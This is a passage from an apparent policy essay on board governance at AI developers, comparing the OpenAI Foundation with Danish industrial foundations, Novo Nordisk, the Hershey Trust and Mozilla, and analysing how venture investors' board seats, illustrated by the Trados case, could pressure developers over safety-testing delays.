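Companies did best when they shared one or two directors with the foundation, which fits the argument that a nonprofit's board needs some inside knowledge. Sharing no directors seemed to hurt companies, but the evidence for this is weaker because it comes from only 7% of the observations, or about eight companies.

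In the Danish data, the amount of overlap made almost no difference once it exceeded a quarter. The OpenAI Foundation shares nine of its 11 directors (82%) with the company. Taken at face value, the Danish figures suggest that cutting this to five would achieve little, and that the Foundation would need to have only about two shared directors. The 25% line is arbitrary, though, so three (27%) might do just as well.

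### Correlation and cause

Profitable companies can more easily afford outside directors and a separate office for the foundation, so profit may cause some of the distance between foundation and company instead of the other way around. Hansmann and Thomsen accept this, and think the raw profit gaps are too large for board structure alone to have caused them.

To test whether profits had shaped structure rather than the reverse, the study also scored 84 of the companies as they had been in 1998. The old scores predicted returns in 2003–2008 about as well as the current scores did, and companies with higher profits in 1998 tended to have slightly lower scores later. This is decent evidence that structure came first, but it depends on a single year of profits, which could have been unusual.

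When the researchers compared each company only with itself over time, the effect shrank almost to zero, at 0.06 percentage points per point of the index. This doesn't refute the main result, because the boards changed so little in five years that the test could easily have missed a real effect. But so little change also means the study has almost no evidence about what happens when a foundation separates boards that used to overlap, which is what critics want OpenAI's foundation to do.

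The study also found that each extra point multiplied the odds of a company replacing its chief executive in a given year by about 1.6. The link seemed stronger when profits were poor. This may be the most relevant finding for OpenAI, since the Foundation's main power is to replace the people who run the company.

Companies whose foundation had a full-time chief executive earned 2.8 percentage points less, which complicates the case for the Foundation building up its own staff. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a full-time chief executive may come to identify with the company and lead the board to do the same. A safety specialist on the Foundation's staff would have a different job, but could also come to see things the company's way.

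### Profit as the measure of success

The study's biggest limitation is that it measured profit. Profit is a reasonable measure for most Danish foundations, because keeping the company healthy is part of their purpose. Under its charter, the Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint maker, puts the company's continuation "on a sound business and economic basis" first and pays for charity out of what is left. Profit is a less suitable measure for OpenAI, because its mission could require the company to earn less.

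One could even read the study as a warning against separate boards. Hansmann and Thomsen think distance from the company makes foundation directors behave like "virtual owners" who want it to prosper. A separate board at the OpenAI Foundation might press OpenAI Group harder for profit than the present board does, to protect the value of the Foundation's stake.

Distance from the company probably helps directors do whatever they believe their job is. The Danish directors mostly believed their job was to look after the founder's company, and they did this better when they were more distant from it. If this interpretation is right, separating OpenAI's boards would help the mission only if the new directors cared more about the mission than about the value of the Foundation's shares.

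### Denmark's savings banks

The study left out foundation-owned banks. A 1988 Danish law let savings associations become companies controlled by foundations. The rules required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board as well. Of the 17 associations that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and foundation directors were partly blamed for monitoring them badly.

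In 2011 the Danish legislature reversed the rule, so that a savings bank's directors could no longer make up a majority of the foundation's board and one person could no longer chair both. According to Hansmann and Thomsen, lawmakers had seen early results from the two researchers' work. A 2012 government committee report then led to a rule for industrial foundations generally, which discourages majority overlap but allows it if the foundation explains why. According to the Danish law journal article *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025* (2025), the governance recommendations for Danish foundations changed again in 2025 but kept their earlier principles.

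A bank is a closer comparison for an AI developer than a brewery, because a bank that takes hidden risks looks profitable until it fails. But many banks with ordinary owners also failed in 2008, and Hansmann and Thomsen suggest another reason for the poor record, that these foundations had no admired founder whose work the directors wanted to continue. The episode is therefore at best weak evidence. If OpenAI Group were a Danish savings bank, the OpenAI Foundation would break both of the 2011 rules, because most of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board and Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

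### Later research

The *Journal of Legal Analysis* published the study in 2021, and no later work seems to have repeated its test of shared boards on new data. More recent research mostly compares foundation-owned companies with other companies.

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) matched listed foundation-owned companies from around the world with similar family-owned and investor-owned ones. The foundation-owned companies' return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. This supports the view that a nonprofit can be a competent owner, but it doesn't support any particular view about the nonprofit's board.

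The same study casts doubt on one part of the Danish index, stock market listing. Listed foundation-owned companies earned about 3.4 percentage points less than comparable private ones, whereas in the Danish sample the listed companies earned far more. The Danish advantage disappeared when Hansmann and Thomsen adjusted for size and the index's other components. OpenAI therefore shouldn't count on a stock market listing to make the Foundation a better overseer.

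*Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), by the same two researchers, comes closer to measuring how well companies pursue a mission. It found that listed foundation-owned companies scored higher than matched companies on environmental and social performance, and that they kept up this work during the financial crisis. So foundation owners seem to care about more than profit, though the comparison can't show whether separate boards make them care more.

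Several industrial foundations, including those behind Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, help fund this research, which is a reason for caution when a study praises foundation ownership. The funding is less of a concern for the finding on shared directors, which was unflattering to most of the foundations in the sample.

### Novo Nordisk

In 2025, as Novo Nordisk was losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, its board and the separate board of the Novo Nordisk Foundation disagreed over how much to change the company's board. The company's board wanted to add a few directors with new skills and keep some continuity, while the Foundation wanted much more change, according to a board statement printed by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025). The Foundation controls 77% of the votes, so the company's board gave way.

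On October 21 the company called a special shareholder meeting and announced that its chair, its vice chair and five independent directors would leave. On November 14, shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Sørensen already chaired the Foundation and had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016.

Particle News' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* reported that Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, abstained and that CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, voted against the new directors. Sørensen promised to look after all shareholders, not just the Foundation.

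The Foundation's intervention supports having separate boards. Two groups of directors looked at the same company and disagreed, the public learned roughly what they disagreed about, and the Foundation got its way 24 days after the announcement. The same nine people would have settled such a question at OpenAI before it reached OpenAI's own foundation.

The outcome is harder to defend, because Sørensen now leads both Novo Nordisk's board and the foundation that should judge how well that board is doing. He seems to see the problem. BioSpace reported that he told investors he planned to stay for two to three years and that the arrangement was not the governance "that we want for the future". He also gave up the chair of Novo Holdings, the company that manages the Foundation's investments. Sharing one chair for a limited time during a crisis is much easier to justify than sharing nine directors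 with no end date.

### The Hershey Trust

The Hershey Trust is the best American comparison. It controls the chocolate maker Hershey for the benefit of a free boarding school for children from low-income families. According to Bunk's *What Hershey’s Century-Old Philanthropy Reveals About OpenAI’s New $130 Billion Foundation*, the trust holds roughly 80% of the votes but only about 28% of the equity. That equity share is close to the OpenAI Foundation's original 26% of OpenAI Group. The trustees are not required to keep control of Hershey, and the OpenAI Foundation's board is likewise not required to keep its Class N stock.

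In 2013 Pennsylvania's attorney general negotiated limits on how many Hershey Trust trustees could sit on the boards of Hershey companies. According to Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees*, no more than three trustees could sit on the chocolate company's board, no more than one could sit on the entertainment and resorts company's board, and nobody could sit on both. The agreement also limited trustees' pay, so part of the concern may have been that trustees were collecting fees from several boards.

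Further inquiries into possible conflicts of interest followed the cap. They cleared the trustees, and the attorney general's office announced a new agreement in July 2016. It limited trustees to ten years of service, with extensions possible, and to $110,000 a year in pay, according to Fortune's *Hershey Trust Reform Deal Is Announced By Pennsylvania AG* (2016). The board would grow from ten members to 13, and the attorney general would get 30 days' notice of new appointments (Fortune (2016)). Half of the existing trustees had to leave by the end of 2017, according to Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*.

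Hershey's terms are much stronger than OpenAI's. On a board of 13, its cap of three shared directors limits the overlap to 23%, within the range where Danish companies did best. OpenAI's 2025 agreements set no maximum. Under a cap like Hershey's, six of OpenAI's nine shared directors would have to leave one of the two boards.

Hershey also shows that attorneys general can seek further changes after obtaining some. The ten-year limit on trustees' service addressed a problem that a cap on board overlap can't fix, which is that trustees who stay for decades become part of the establishment they oversee. OpenAI's agreements have no term limits.

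### Mozilla

The Mozilla Foundation, a California nonprofit, owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser and has its own board. For many years Mitchell Baker chaired both boards. Her dual role was less of a conflict than it would be at OpenAI, because the corporation has no outside stockholders whose returns a shared director would have to consider.

A nonprofit that fully owns a company still faces commercial pressure. Most of the Mozilla Corporation's revenue has come from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine and makes a competing browser. A fully separate foundation board would have faced the same dependence. OpenAI could not easily copy Mozilla's structure, because it needs far more capital than a nonprofit can supply.

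### What carries over to an AI developer

The Danish evidence is least informative about companies in which outsiders own most of the equity. The foundation owned the whole company in 58% of the observations. It owned a quarter of the equity or less, as the OpenAI Foundation now seems to, in only 4%, or about four companies. When a Danish foundation accepts lower profits, it usually bears most of the cost itself, but at OpenAI other investors would bear most of it.

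Danish foundation directors also rarely, if ever, owned stock in the company. Several of OpenAI's directors have business ties to it, and separating the boards would help less if the new Foundation directors had similar ties.

AI developers also change faster than the foundation-owned companies in these studies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues) found that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often than other companies do. The 1998 scores predicted profits five to ten years later, which suggests that a well-placed board improves a company slowly, through many appointments and decisions. That pace is fast enough for a brewery, but an AI developer can train and release several models in a year, and a problem like the Hugging Face break-in can develop within weeks. The Danish evidence is therefore more relevant to the Foundation's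 power to choose directors than to the Safety and Security Committee's power to stop a release.

Findings about harm to outsiders are the hardest to apply to AI developers, because return on assets reflects only the harm that a company pays for. Suppose a developer saves $100 million by skipping a safety test, which creates a 1% chance of $50 billion in damage to other people. The expected damage is $500 million, five times the saving. But 99 times out of 100 there is no damage, profits rise, and a study like Hansmann and Thomsen's would count the board as a success. To find out whether separate boards prevent such decisions, researchers would have to compare safety incidents and delayed releases across many developers, but very few developers are controlled by a nonprofit.

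## What an investor's board seat does

In more than half of the Danish data, the foundation owned the whole company, so there were no outside investors to put on the board. Companies backed by venture capital do have outside investors. A venture capital (VC) fund raises money from investors such as pension funds, buys shares in young companies, and tries to sell the shares at a large profit within several years. Startups often fail, and *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes a board seat as one concrete way for investors to reduce their risk. The seat gives the fund a vote on nearly all of the company's important decisions. At an AI developer, these could include how long to test a model before selling it.

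### How an investor gets a seat

Founders and employees usually hold common stock, while a venture fund nearly always buys preferred stock. The main difference is the liquidation preference. When someone buys the startup, the preferred stockholders get a set amount, usually at least what they paid, before the common stockholders get anything. They can convert their shares to common stock if that pays better. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for 20% of a startup. If a buyer later pays $30 million for the company, the fund takes its $10 million, because 20% of the price would be only $6 million. If the buyer pays $100 million, the fund converts and takes $20 million.

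The fund negotiates its board seat in the deal in which it buys its shares. The company's certificate can give the new preferred stock the right to elect a director, or the main stockholders can sign a voting agreement promising to vote for whomever the fund names. Ewens and Malenko (2025) report in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* that startups almost always settle these rights when they sell new shares. A company that raises money several times can therefore end up with several investor directors.

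Investors gradually gained a majority of the board seats at Trados, a maker of translation software whose sale in 2005 led to an important Delaware case. Laster (2013), the judge, recounts in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* that a predecessor of Wachovia's investment arm invested $5 million in 2000 and got the right to name one director. The investment firm Hg got the same right that year. Sequoia Capital gained two seats in 2002, when Trados merged with a startup that Sequoia had backed, and the Swiss firm Invision got one after investing $2 million. By the time of the sale, investors had chosen five of the seven directors, and the other two were managers.

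Investors usually get veto rights as well. Wachovia could use its preferred stock in Trados to block new shares, dividends, share buybacks, a sale of the company, and changes to the certificate of incorporation or the number of directors.

Broughman and Fried (2010), in *Renegotiation of Cash Flow Rights in the Sale of VC-Backed Firms*, consider board control more important than vetoes because a board majority can replace the managers or put the company up for sale, while a veto can only stop a deal. But vetoes still matter at a company with a mission. An investor who can block changes to the certificate of incorporation can stop the company from strengthening its stated public benefit, and one who can block the issue of new shares can stop it from raising money from more patient investors.

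### What a director gets that a stockholder does not

A director votes on many things that stockholders rarely vote on, such as the budget, the chief executive's pay and whether to borrow money. A director also sees plans early enough to change them. Delaware law lets a director inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, whereas a stockholder must show a proper purpose and normally sees much less.

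A board seat comes with a duty to act for the company, whereas Delaware stockholders can generally vote their shares for their own profit. A fund can consider only its own returns when it vetoes a merger as a stockholder, but a partner of the fund who votes on that merger as a director has to act for the company. A mission-driven company that refuses an investor a seat but grants it strong vetoes may therefore gain less than it seems to, at least on the decisions those vetoes cover.

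### Duties to the company and to the fund

An investor director owes the company and all its stockholders the same care and loyalty as any other director. The director is often also a partner in the fund that invested, and owes duties to that fund too. Under the *Weinberger* rule, which also applies to OpenAI's shared directors, owing one set of duties does not reduce the other. Laster applied this rule to venture funds. A fund's partner has a conflict only once the fund's interests diverge from those of the other stockholders.

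When preferred and common stockholders want different things, the board should generally favor the common stockholders, as long as it keeps its contractual promises to the preferred. Preferred stockholders negotiated their special rights and can enforce them as a contract. Common stockholders get whatever is left, so they depend much more on the directors' judgment.

Some scholars think directors should instead maximize the combined value of all the stock. Laster rejected this, partly because it would make directors' decisions more complicated and directors less accountable. He compared it to a law that lets directors weigh the interests of many groups, which is roughly what a PBC's directors have to do. His worry applies to them too, because a director who favors the fund can more easily present the decision as a reasonable balance, and owning stock does not by itself count as a conflict.

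### The sale of Trados

By early 2004, Trados had growing revenue but was losing money and running short of cash. In April the board fired its chief executive. In July a competitor, SDL, offered $40 million for the company, and the board rejected it as too low. A new chief executive, Joseph Campbell, started in August, and by the fourth quarter Trados had record revenue of $8.7 million and a record profit of $1.1 million.

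In February 2005 Campbell gave the board a plan for staying independent. He testified that the discussion lasted 15 minutes, and Laster found that there was "zero interest in funding it". SDL bought Trados that July for $60 million.

By then, the preferred stockholders' claim had grown to $57.9 million, including unpaid dividends. A $60 million sale would have left $2.1 million for the common stockholders. But the board had also promised managers a share of any sale price above $30 million, and at $60 million their share was 13%.

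| Recipient | Actual payment | Payment without the managers' plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers, under the plan | $7.8 million | Nothing |
| Preferred stockholders | $52.2 million | $57.9 million |
| Common stockholders | Nothing | $2.1 million |

Marc Christen, who owned about 5% of the common stock, sued. He argued that the directors should have kept Trados going, in the hope that the common stock would eventually be worth something.

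The two groups of stockholders had very different incentives, which the opinion illustrates with an example by Broughman and Fried. A startup's preferred stockholders have a claim to the first $50 million. In a year, the company is equally likely to be worth $90 million or nothing, so a buyer offers $45 million today. The preferred stockholders would get all $45 million from a sale, while waiting gives them an even chance of $50 million, worth $25 million on average. The common stockholders would get nothing from a sale, but waiting gives them an even chance of $40 million, worth $20 million on average.

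A sale at $45 million only moves money from one group of stockholders to the other. But the preferred stockholders would also gain from a sale at $30 million, even though the company is worth $45 million on average, so a board they controlled could approve a sale that wasted $15 million. This conflict is worst at companies doing moderately well. If a company is a great success, the fund converts its shares to common stock and wants the same thing as everyone else.

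### Why the directors won

The judge found that six of the seven Trados directors had a conflict of interest. Campbell and the founder, Jochen Hummel, would receive large payments and jobs at SDL. Three directors were fiduciaries for funds with preferred stock. The sixth, Joseph Prang, was a technology executive with close ties to Sequoia. Because most of the board had a conflict, the directors had to prove that the sale was entirely fair.

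The Trados board handled the process badly. It did not set up a special committee or seek a vote of the common stockholders who had no stake in the other side. One director admitted in a deposition that the board had not discussed how the two groups' interests differed. At trial, several directors said they had considered all of Trados's stakeholders, but Laster noticed that the benefits they mentioned tended to match their own interests.

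The directors proved that the price was fair. Their expert used Campbell's optimistic forecasts and still valued Trados at $51.9 million, less than SDL paid and less than the preferred stockholders were owed. The company also had to grow quickly just to keep up with the 8% annual dividend on the preferred stock. Laster concluded that the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale, so its holders had lost nothing.

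This reasoning is a little uncomfortable, because the funds had helped make the independent plan unrealistic by refusing to invest more. Other venture funds would not have invested without them. But the funds were entitled to refuse, and more money might not have changed the result, because the expert's valuation already assumed that the plan would work.

The decision is less reassuring for a company with a mission. A court can estimate the value of common stock and compare it with what the stockholders received. Estimating how far an early release had set back a mission to benefit humanity would be much harder, and the mission's intended beneficiaries can't sue under the PBC statute.

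### How a seat creates pressure for profit

A venture fund must return its investors' money before its limited life ends. Broughman and Fried (2013), in *Carrots and Sticks*, point out that a fund may want to sell a company because this deadline is near, or because it is raising its next fund and wants to show that it can sell its investments. A fund with preferred stock also bears much of the loss if a company stays independent and then fails.

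Venture funds usually hope to make ten times their money in five years, which is about 58% a year. A company can grow steadily and still fall far short of this. By the end of 2002, Sameer Gandhi, Sequoia's partner on the Trados board, had decided to spend little time on the company beyond board meetings. In a 2003 report to his partners, he wrote: "We do not own enough of the company to generate a meaningful return." At an AI developer, a six-month delay could matter a lot to a fund with only a year left to sell, even if it might hardly matter to a patient owner.

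Directors can apply pressure more directly through their votes on the chief executive and the budget. After the Trados board fired the chief executive, it made Hummel acting president but told him to consult two investor directors before taking any material action. At an AI developer, directors could similarly weaken safety without voting against it directly, by choosing a chief executive who liked fast releases or approving a budget with too little computing power for safety tests.

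Pay can be even more effective. David Scanlan, the investor director from Wachovia, suggested the plan that rewarded Trados's managers for a sale. Hummel received $1.092 million under the plan, instead of the roughly $0.5 million he would have received for his common stock at a price of $60 million. The plan also reduced managers' payments by whatever they got as stockholders, so they had little reason to hold out for a price at which the common stock would be worth something. If an AI developer's board paid bonuses for reaching a revenue target or listing the company by a certain date, managers would have a similar reason to release models early.

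A board seat also gives an investor information. Delaware courts have generally let a director who represents a fund share board information with it, which helps the fund decide whether to invest again. Gandhi and Hg's Lisa Stone regularly told their partners about Trados's finances and prospects. When Campbell asked the funds for more money in September 2004, each of them declined. A director can influence managers without threatening them if they know that the next investment may depend on what the director reports.

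Investors can also influence directors who do not work for them. Sequoia had chosen Prang for the Trados board. He also ran another company that Sequoia had backed, where Gandhi was a director. He had invested about $300,000 in three Sequoia funds. Laster found that these ties compromised his independence. Counting only the funds' own partners would therefore have understated the number of directors with ties to investors.

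### A safety delay seen by a fund and by a mission-only director

Suppose an AI developer is worth $10 billion, and a fund paid $500 million for a 10% stake that is now worth $1 billion. The company could release a new model today or test it for another six months. Releasing it today would carry a 2% chance of an accident that would do $30 billion of harm to other people and reduce the company's value to $3 billion. The extra tests would prevent the accident, but they would reduce the company's value by $400 million, and users would lose $200 million in benefits while they waited.

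After an accident, the fund could sell the company and claim its $500 million preference, which is more than 10% of $3 billion. The fund and a director who cares only about the mission would therefore see the choice like this:

| Expected result | Release today | Test for six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the fund's stake | $990 million | $960 million |
| Harm to other people | $600 million | None |
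| Benefits that users lose by waiting | None | $200 million |

The fund does $30 million better if the company releases the model today than if it delays. The mission-only director would choose the delay, because it prevents $600 million of expected harm and costs users $200 million. The fund would favor the delay only if the chance of an accident were above 8%, while the mission-only director would favor it above about 0.7%.

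The liquidation preference accounts for only $4 million of the fund's $30 million. An employee with common stock, or an ordinary director trying to maximize the company's value, would also choose to release the model. The conflict in Trados was between two groups of stockholders, but here it is between all the stockholders and the public. Going public usually ends the first conflict, because venture funds then convert their preferred stock to common stock, but it doesn't resolve the second. Keeping investors off the board would also help little if the remaining directors cared mainly about the company's value.

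A deadline would make the fund's position more extreme. If the fund sold its shares while much of the danger still lay ahead, the buyers would bear the remaining risk. The fund would lose from that risk only if the buyers noticed it and paid less for the shares.

A PBC's investor director must consider more than the first row of the table, and a conscientious one might well vote for the delay. But the director may then have to explain the vote to partners who have just lost $30 million.

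### What studies of startup boards have found

Ewens and Malenko studied the boards of 7,780 American startups from 2002 to 2017. Commercial databases often omit or misclassify directors, so the researchers combined one database with securities filings and checked many directors by hand. The average board had 4.5 members, of whom about two represented investors, 1.7 were executives, and 0.8 were independent. The researchers counted directors as independent if they were not employees or founders and had no affiliation with an investor.

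Investors gained control gradually. Founders and other executives had a majority on 47% of boards at the first round of financing. At the second round, neither side had a majority on 36% of boards, so independent directors could decide disputes. By the fourth round, investors had a majority on 62%. The founders' shrinking ownership explained only part of this change.

A mission-driven developer should therefore think about later investors when it gives its first investor a board seat. An independent director with the deciding vote may not protect the mission either. Ewens and Malenko argue that these directors mediate between founders and investors. They found that such a director was 19% more likely when a startup's first investors included a fund with a record of replacing chief executives. But founders and investors both own stock, so a fair compromise between them could still leave out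 the public's interests.

Investors' control also depends on how much a company needs their money. Investors controlled 60% of boards after the second round among startups that first raised money in 2003, but only about 25% in the 2013 group. Venture money had become easier to get, which gave founders more bargaining power.

The study also used the 2006 launch of Amazon's cloud computing service as a natural experiment. The service let some startups rent computers they would previously have had to buy. In the industries that benefited most, investors became less likely to control startups, relative to other industries. AI developers need far more capital than most startups, which should strengthen investors' bargaining position. But a developer that many investors want to buy into may be able to refuse them board seats.

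Broughman and Fried studied how board control affected what venture capital funds received in the sales of 50 Silicon Valley companies in 2003 and 2004. The average sale price was $55 million. In 11 of these sales, the funds gave common stockholders part of the money that the funds were entitled to as preferred stockholders. These payments averaged $3.7 million, or about 11% of the funds' claim. Other things being equal, the expected payment was about $1.5 million higher when the funds lacked a board majority and so needed at least one other director's vote.

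Their later article on the same 50 companies also covered the bonuses that funds paid executives for completing a sale, which averaged $1.63 million across 16 sales. In 45% of the companies, funds offered some kind of payment to executives, common stockholders or both. These payments averaged 9% of the sale price, so the 13% at Trados was above average. Open threats, such as blacklisting a founder who refused to cooperate, were rare.

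These results suggest that a board majority is worth money to a fund, and that funds without one usually pay for votes instead of forcing a sale. But the sample was small and came from a period soon after the dot-com crash, when many startups were selling cheaply.

Neither research project measured whether investor directors made a company more or less faithful to a mission. Broughman and Fried looked at who got the money from a sale, and Ewens and Malenko looked mainly at who controlled the board. Delaware did not have PBCs until August 2013, so none of the 50 companies Broughman and Fried studied could have been a Delaware PBC when it was sold. No comparable study seems to have tested whether PBCs with investor directors behave differently from those without them.

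### The case for investor seats

Investors have a strong reason to watch founders closely, because they lose money if a founder wastes it. This oversight partly succeeded at Trados. The company replaced a chief executive who had repeatedly missed his budgets, and it had a record quarter within months. Laster wrote that there was "nothing inherently pernicious" about the usual features of venture investors' stock, which help protect investors from founders who act in their own interest.

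An investor director could be a very important check on the founder of an AI developer. A founder with too much power may be a bigger danger to the mission than any investor, and other directors may owe their seats to the founder. An investor director has the money and the motive to object, and is most likely to do so when the founder's conduct threatens the company's value, as fraud or a serious security failure would. An objection is less likely when the founder is making the company richer by taking risks with other people's safety.

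Investor directors also bring experience. Many have seen dozens of companies hire executives, prepare for a listing or survive a bad year, and they can recruit people from their funds' networks. A company could get much of this advice without giving the adviser a vote, but people may work harder on its problems when they share responsibility for its decisions.

Seats can also make capital cheaper. Suppose a fund would pay $1 billion for 10% of a company if it got a seat, but would want 11% without one. The seat would save the other stockholders about 1% of the company, or roughly $100 million. A mission-driven developer could spend that money on safety research. This is a good bargain if the investor has one vote out of nine, but not if the seat gives investors a majority or the deciding vote on when to release models.

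Finally, everyone knows whom an investor director represents. Other directors can take this into account when they weigh the director's arguments, and can ask the director to leave when the fund has a conflict. This is harder when the tie is hidden, as with Prang, who at first denied at trial that Sequoia had chosen him but eventually conceded it.

Disclosing an interest helps only if the board acts on the disclosure. Gandhi testified at the Trados trial that there was "no conflict" between preferred and common stockholders, and the board never set up a committee to look after the common stockholders. Laster wrote that if a properly advised independent committee had approved the sale, the court might well have deferred to its decision.

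An AI developer could decide in advance that investor directors will stay out of decisions about delaying a model. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee, and it would be easy to add a rule keeping investor directors off it. On a board of nine with two investor directors, seven people could still serve. But if the company had paid those seven mostly in stock, they would have much the same reason as the investors to release the model without delay.

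## Investors on the boards of AI developers

Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI Group after the October 2025 restructuring, and Amazon now owns almost 15% of Anthropic, but neither investor has a director on the board of the developer it funds. Spark Capital, a venture fund that invested far less, is the only outside investor known to have a partner on either developer's board. A rule that kept investor directors out of safety decisions at these two developers would currently affect only that partner.

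### Who has a seat

The table gives the latest public information about each investor. Some entries are more than a year old, because private companies rarely publish their board agreements.

| Developer | Investor | Place on the board | As of | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | No director; gave up its observer in July 2024 | December 2026 | Company statements |
| OpenAI | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | No director; no observer announced | December 2026 | List of directors |
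| Anthropic | Spark Capital | One director with a vote | November 2026 | Company statement and press reports |
| Anthropic | Amazon | No director; non-voting shares | November 2026 | Prospectus |
| Anthropic | Google | No director; non-voting shares; no observer in early 2025 | November 2026 | Prospectus and court disclosures |
| Mistral | ASML | Seat on an advisory committee | September 2025 | ASML's announcement |
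| Mistral | Andreessen Horowitz | One director | Early 2025 | Press reports |
| xAI | Valor Equity Partners | Its founder sat on the board of SpaceX, which bought xAI | February 2026 | Press reports |
| Thinking Machines Lab | All investors | The founder can outvote every other director combined | June 2025 | Press reports |

In September 2025, ASML, the Dutch company that makes chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral and became its largest shareholder, with about 11%. ASML announced that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, would join Mistral's strategic committee, and described the role as advisory. Anjney Midha, then a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, had a seat on Mistral's board. As at Anthropic, a venture fund got a stronger formal position than a bigger industrial investor.

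Investors' seats matter less at xAI because Elon Musk controls the company. xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation until it dropped that status in 2024. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX's board has long included investors such as Antonio Gracias, whose firm Valor Equity Partners also backed xAI, but Musk holds most of the voting power.

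Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and reportedly has a board vote that outweighs those of all the other directors combined. Delaware law allows a company's certificate of incorporation to give some directors more votes than others. Under this arrangement, investors could not outvote Murati even if they filled every other seat, but the board also could not overrule her if she acted against the company's interests.

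### Reid Hoffman at OpenAI

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2018, the year before his charitable foundation invested in OpenAI's capped-profit partnership. He was also a director of Microsoft, which put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and a partner at Greylock, a venture firm that invests in AI startups. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which was building a rival chatbot.

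Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023, saying he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest because Greylock would be investing in companies that used OpenAI's models. This was a good reason to leave, but his ties to Microsoft and Inflection look like more serious conflicts. A startup that uses OpenAI's models wants to pay less for them, whereas Inflection was competing for OpenAI's customers and Microsoft was negotiating with OpenAI over billions of dollars.

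The nonprofit's directors chose Hoffman, and no investor had a contractual right to put him on the board. A ban on directors elected by investors would therefore not have kept him off. A rule about directors' outside interests would have been more useful.

His departure also helped to change who controlled the board. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in the same year, and OpenAI did not replace any of the three before November. The board shrank from nine directors to six, and four of the six dismissed Altman. Four votes would have been one short of a majority on a board of nine. A company that removes conflicted directors should therefore replace them quickly, even when each departure makes sense by itself.

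### Observers from Microsoft and Apple

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by November 2023 but had no seat on the board that dismissed Altman. On November 29, after Altman had returned as CEO, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer. Press reports in January 2024 identified the observer as Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice president.

A board observer can't vote and normally doesn't owe the company a fiduciary duty. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a federal appeals court decided that two observers did not have the same legal liability as directors for a company's share offering, because they could not vote, stockholders could not vote them out, and their loyalty was to the firm that had placed them there.

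A board observer appointed by an investor is freer than an investor's director to consider only the investor's interests. Confidentiality promises usually limit what the observer can do with board information, and boards often reserve the right to send observers out of the room. But an observer who objects to a delay can still influence the directors, especially if they expect to need more money from the investor.

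Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. It told OpenAI in a letter that the new board had made significant progress and that Microsoft no longer needed an observer. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already looking at the partnership. Microsoft did not give their scrutiny as its reason, but it probably made the decision easier.

Apple nearly got a similar seat. Bloomberg reported at the start of that month that Phil Schiller, who runs Apple's App Store, would become a board observer under a deal to put ChatGPT on iPhones. Apple had not invested in OpenAI, so it would have earned the seat by bringing in users. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Apple would not take it. OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with partners such as Microsoft and Apple and with investors such as Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures.

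### The $110 billion round

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment on February 27, of which Amazon would provide $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so the three investors together were buying about 13% of the company, and Amazon alone about 6%.

There is no public sign that Amazon, Nvidia or SoftBank gained a seat or an observer on OpenAI Group's board. None of the nine directors works for any of these companies, and the two who joined after the deal run banks.

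OpenAI Group generally can't sell an investor the right to elect a director unless the Foundation agrees, because the 2025 agreements require the Foundation's written approval for most new stock with votes in director elections. This is one of the clearer benefits of the Class N stock. The Foundation could still privately promise to appoint someone an investor suggested, though the connection would often be obvious from where that person works.

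An observer would be easier to add, because the list of changes that need the Foundation's approval does not include observers. OpenAI Group's board could probably admit one by contract. But the main objection to an investor's observer is that the role lets the investor put pressure on the board and get information from it, so the Foundation should want a say in this too.

### What Yasmin Razavi's seat could block

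Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, sits on Anthropic's board. Spark led a $450 million investment round in Anthropic in May 2023, according to *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C* (2023), an announcement by Gunderson Dettmer, the law firm that represented Spark. The news site Coinspeaker reported that Razavi joined the board after the deal. The Currency's *The investors with a new way to win in Silicon Valley* describes her as the board's only outside investor, and Anthropic listed her among its seven directors when it announced another board appointment in 2026.

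Until the public offering, Anthropic's preferred stockholders had the right to elect one director. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, an online commentary on an early charter, describes a board of five on which the Long-Term Benefit Trust would eventually elect three directors and the preferred and common stockholders would control the other two seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, describes the larger board that existed in October 2026, on which the trust had four seats, the common stockholders had two, and the preferred stockholders still had one. loops infers that Razavi held the preferred stockholders' seat, which seems right, since the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei held the common stockholders' seats.

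The seat once came with a limited veto. Under the charter in force in 2025, certain decisions could require approval from either the preferred stockholders' director or at least 61% of the directors then serving. If Razavi objected, such a decision could need more directors' votes, depending on the size of the board.

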